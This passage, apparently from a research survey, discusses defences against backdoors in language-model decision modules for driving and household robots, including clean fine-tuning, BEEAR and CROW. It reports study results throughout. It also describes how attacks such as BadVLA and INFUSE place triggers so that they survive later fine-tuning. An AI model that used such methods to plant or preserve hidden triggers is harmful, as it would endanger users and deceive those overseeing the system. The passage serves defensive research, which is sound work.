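Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor from a decision module probably depends most on whether the clean examples contain the trigger or something close to it. The kitchen trigger would be the easiest to remove, because an ordinary set of household chores includes many visits to the kitchen, each with a correct program that leaves the knife alone. Fine-tuning on those chores would train the model on triggered inputs with correct answers, even if the user didn't know about the trigger.

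The grey bin is less common, but a varied set of street scenes would include other obstacles and perhaps some bins. Such examples could sharply reduce attack success, as BALD's near misses did until Jiao and colleagues added the reasoning templates. A user's clean examples would also lack those templates. The comparison is imperfect, because the near misses were part of the original training and the user's examples would come later.

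Scenario backdoors may also leave more errors for clean training to correct. Models with these backdoors chose the wrong lane more often in ordinary scenes, probably in part because the backdoor fired by accident. The corrections $e_j$ in the formula would then be larger, and they would act on the response that the user wants to remove. As in *Sleeper Agents*, the danger is that the training could remove only the accidental firings and leave the model reacting to the real trigger.

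Fine-tuning on clean data probably removes a scenario trigger more easily than a rare phrase if the data cover similar situations, and about as easily if they don't. Nobody has measured this on a driving model. A simple test would be to repeat BALD's clean training with the grey bin as the trigger, once with obstacles in the clean set and once without.

### BEEAR: training against an imagined trigger

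A user who can't find the trigger can try to imitate its effect inside the model. Zeng and colleagues found that a trigger shifts a backdoored model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the request. Their defence, BEEAR, searches for such a shift and trains the model to resist it.

The user supplies requests together with examples of wanted and unwanted answers. For a chat model, the wanted answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, and the unwanted answer can simply begin with "Sure". BEEAR then repeats two steps. In the search step, it leaves the model alone and looks for a shift $\delta$ that produces the unwanted answers:

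$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{unwanted}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{wanted}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output for request $x_i$ when $\delta$ is added to its activations in one layer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the output matches the given answer. The same $\delta$ has to work for all $N$ requests, as a real trigger would. In the training step, BEEAR keeps $\delta$ in place and adjusts the weights until the model gives the wanted answers despite it. It also trains on ordinary tasks so that the model stays useful.

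The user has no example of the trigger $t$, but $\delta$ stands in for its effect, so training can act directly on the harmful response, which clean training does not do.

Zeng and colleagues tested the BEEAR defence on eight models. In seven of them, the trigger made the model comply with dangerous requests. BEEAR reduced compliance from 82.5–99.2% to 0–9.2%, and scores on a general helpfulness test rose slightly. The eighth model was a small-scale replica of *Sleeper Agents* based on Mistral-7B. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before the defence and on none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, the true rate afterwards could still be almost 20%.

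Searching for trigger words in the input worked less well than BEEAR. When the real trigger was at the beginning of the prompt but the search looked for it at the end, 79% of attacks still succeeded after the defence, compared with 8% for BEEAR. The search also took about 21 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

BEEAR could suit a driving model with a grey-bin trigger, because the user can name the unwanted action without knowing the trigger. The user would collect scenes with obstacles and mark slowing down as wanted and speeding up as unwanted. They would also include scenes in which speeding up is correct, so that the model doesn't become too cautious. Lane choice is harder to handle because the worse lane is sometimes the left and sometimes the right, and it is unclear whether one shift could represent "choose the worse lane".

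The household robot's backdoor is even harder to remove, because the defender would have to think of laying a knife on a bed, or at least of something similar. Zeng and colleagues warn that their method may fail when the unwanted behaviour the defender describes is very different from the attacker's.

### CROW: smoothing the path through the layers

CROW needs no description of the harmful behaviour. It relies on an observation that Min and colleagues made about the layers of a language model. On normal text, the activations change gradually from one layer to the next, but a trigger can make them change abruptly. They measure this with the loss

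$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

where $H_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for word fragment $t$ after layer $l$, $T$ is the number of fragments and $N$ is the number of layers. If two successive vectors point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and they add nothing to the loss.

CROW slightly disturbs the input vectors of a clean example in the direction that most increases this loss, to imitate the disruption from a trigger. It then trains the model to keep the loss low despite the disturbance, while still predicting the clean text, in order to stop small disturbances from growing. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would be about 21 times as large at the end. The trigger would have much less influence on the output if the layers preserved the disturbance's size.

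With 100 clean examples and less than four minutes of training per model, CROW reduced the success rates of many attacks to almost zero. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the success rate of a backdoor that changed the tone of answers from 65% to 0.5%, compared with 21.7% for plain fine-tuning. In the main comparison, 4 of the 30 success rates are above 5%, although Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brought them below that level. The highest is 25%, for an attack that spreads its trigger over several parts of the prompt. A stronger setting lowered one of the high results from 19.6% to below 3%, but a real user could not choose the setting this way because it requires measuring the attack with the trigger.

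Li and colleagues later got much worse results. After CROW, their "fast food" backdoor still worked 89.8% of the time for recommendations and 93.1% for false statements, and handcrafted triggers still worked 64% to 86% of the time. Three of CROW's four developers took part in this study, so a faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the difference.

The models, tasks and amount of poison all differed. Min and colleagues poisoned less than 1% of the training data, whereas Li and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones. Another reason, the later study suggests, is that the activations may not change abruptly when both the trigger and the answer look like ordinary text. If so, CROW would be more promising against the trigger "in Arcane parlance" than against a grey bin whose description and accompanying argument are in ordinary English.

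Smoothing may also be a poor fit for driving, because changing one word in a scene description, such as "green" to "red" for a traffic light, should completely change the decision. Min and colleagues found that stronger smoothing lowered helpfulness scores in chat. Anyone who used CROW on a decision module would need to check that the module still reacted to small but important details. BEEAR and CROW require access to the model's internals, so they cannot be used on GPT-3.5 or PaLM2.

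### Backdoors designed to survive

The defences so far mostly face attackers who did not plan for later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes an attacker who plans for it, but who acts only before releasing the model and doesn't know how users will fine-tune it. After clean fine-tuning, the resulting backdoors succeed two to four times as often as those from earlier attacks.

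That study also found that methods for preventing a model from forgetting earlier skills can help a backdoor persist. Some of these methods keep important weights close to their old values, and the backdoor may depend on the same weights. A developer who uses such a method when updating a driving model for a new city, so that it can still drive in the old one, could also preserve the backdoor.

In robot models, whether further fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends heavily on which parts of the model the user trains. *BadVLA* (2025) attacks vision-language-action models in two stages. The first changes the part that processes images, so that a trigger such as a red mug produces internal features far from those of any normal picture. The second freezes that part and trains the rest on clean data only. The rest of the model never learns to handle the unusual features, so when they appear the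 robot moves erratically and fails its task. On OpenVLA, the attack success rate averaged 96% to 98% for three kinds of trigger.

The abstract of *BadVLA* also claims that the backdoor is robust to fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) compares BadVLA with its own attack, INFUSE, and reports a quite different result.

| Attack success after clean fine-tuning | LIBERO (simulation) | SimplerEnv (simulation) | Real robot tasks |
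|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 31.7% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| INFUSE | 95.3% | 91.7% | 79.8% |

The two claims about BadVLA may both be true. BadVLA's second stage is already a form of clean fine-tuning, and the backdoor survives it because the image-processing part stays frozen. Further fine-tuning with the same part frozen would leave the backdoor intact, but training the whole model could pull the strange features back towards normal. The low figures come from a paper presenting a rival attack, so an independent test would be useful.

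INFUSE places the backdoor only in parts of the model that change little during ordinary fine-tuning, so clean training can hardly remove it. A possible defence is for a user with a trusted copy of the original model to restore those parts from it and then retrain the rest. The restored and retrained parts might not work well together at first, so the user would have to check that the robot could still do its job.

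Longer training may not help much either. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), an object triggers a backdoor that redirects a robot arm's movements. Researchers fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data and, at each stage, ran 500 tests with the trigger and 500 without it.

| Clean fine-tuning | Attack success | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
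| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

The study attributes part of the decline in attack success to a general loss of skill, since a clumsier robot also carries out the attacker's movements less well. This explanation fits the later steps better than the early ones. In the first 1,000 steps, attack success fell by 9 points and ordinary success by only 0.6, so the training weakened the backdoor itself. Over the next 4,000 steps, both fell by about 4 points, so the additional training was mostly making the robot worse at everything.

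The backdoor in that study is in the model's main weights, so there is no separate file to remove. If an attacker instead publishes a LoRA adaptation as a separate file, deleting it removes both the backdoor and the driving skill, provided that the general model underneath comes from a trusted source. The user can then fine-tune that model on clean examples. A LLaMA2-7B model trained this way chooses lanes as well as the backdoored one. Retraining takes more clean data than a short repair might, but it doesn't depend on erasing a trigger that the user has never seen.
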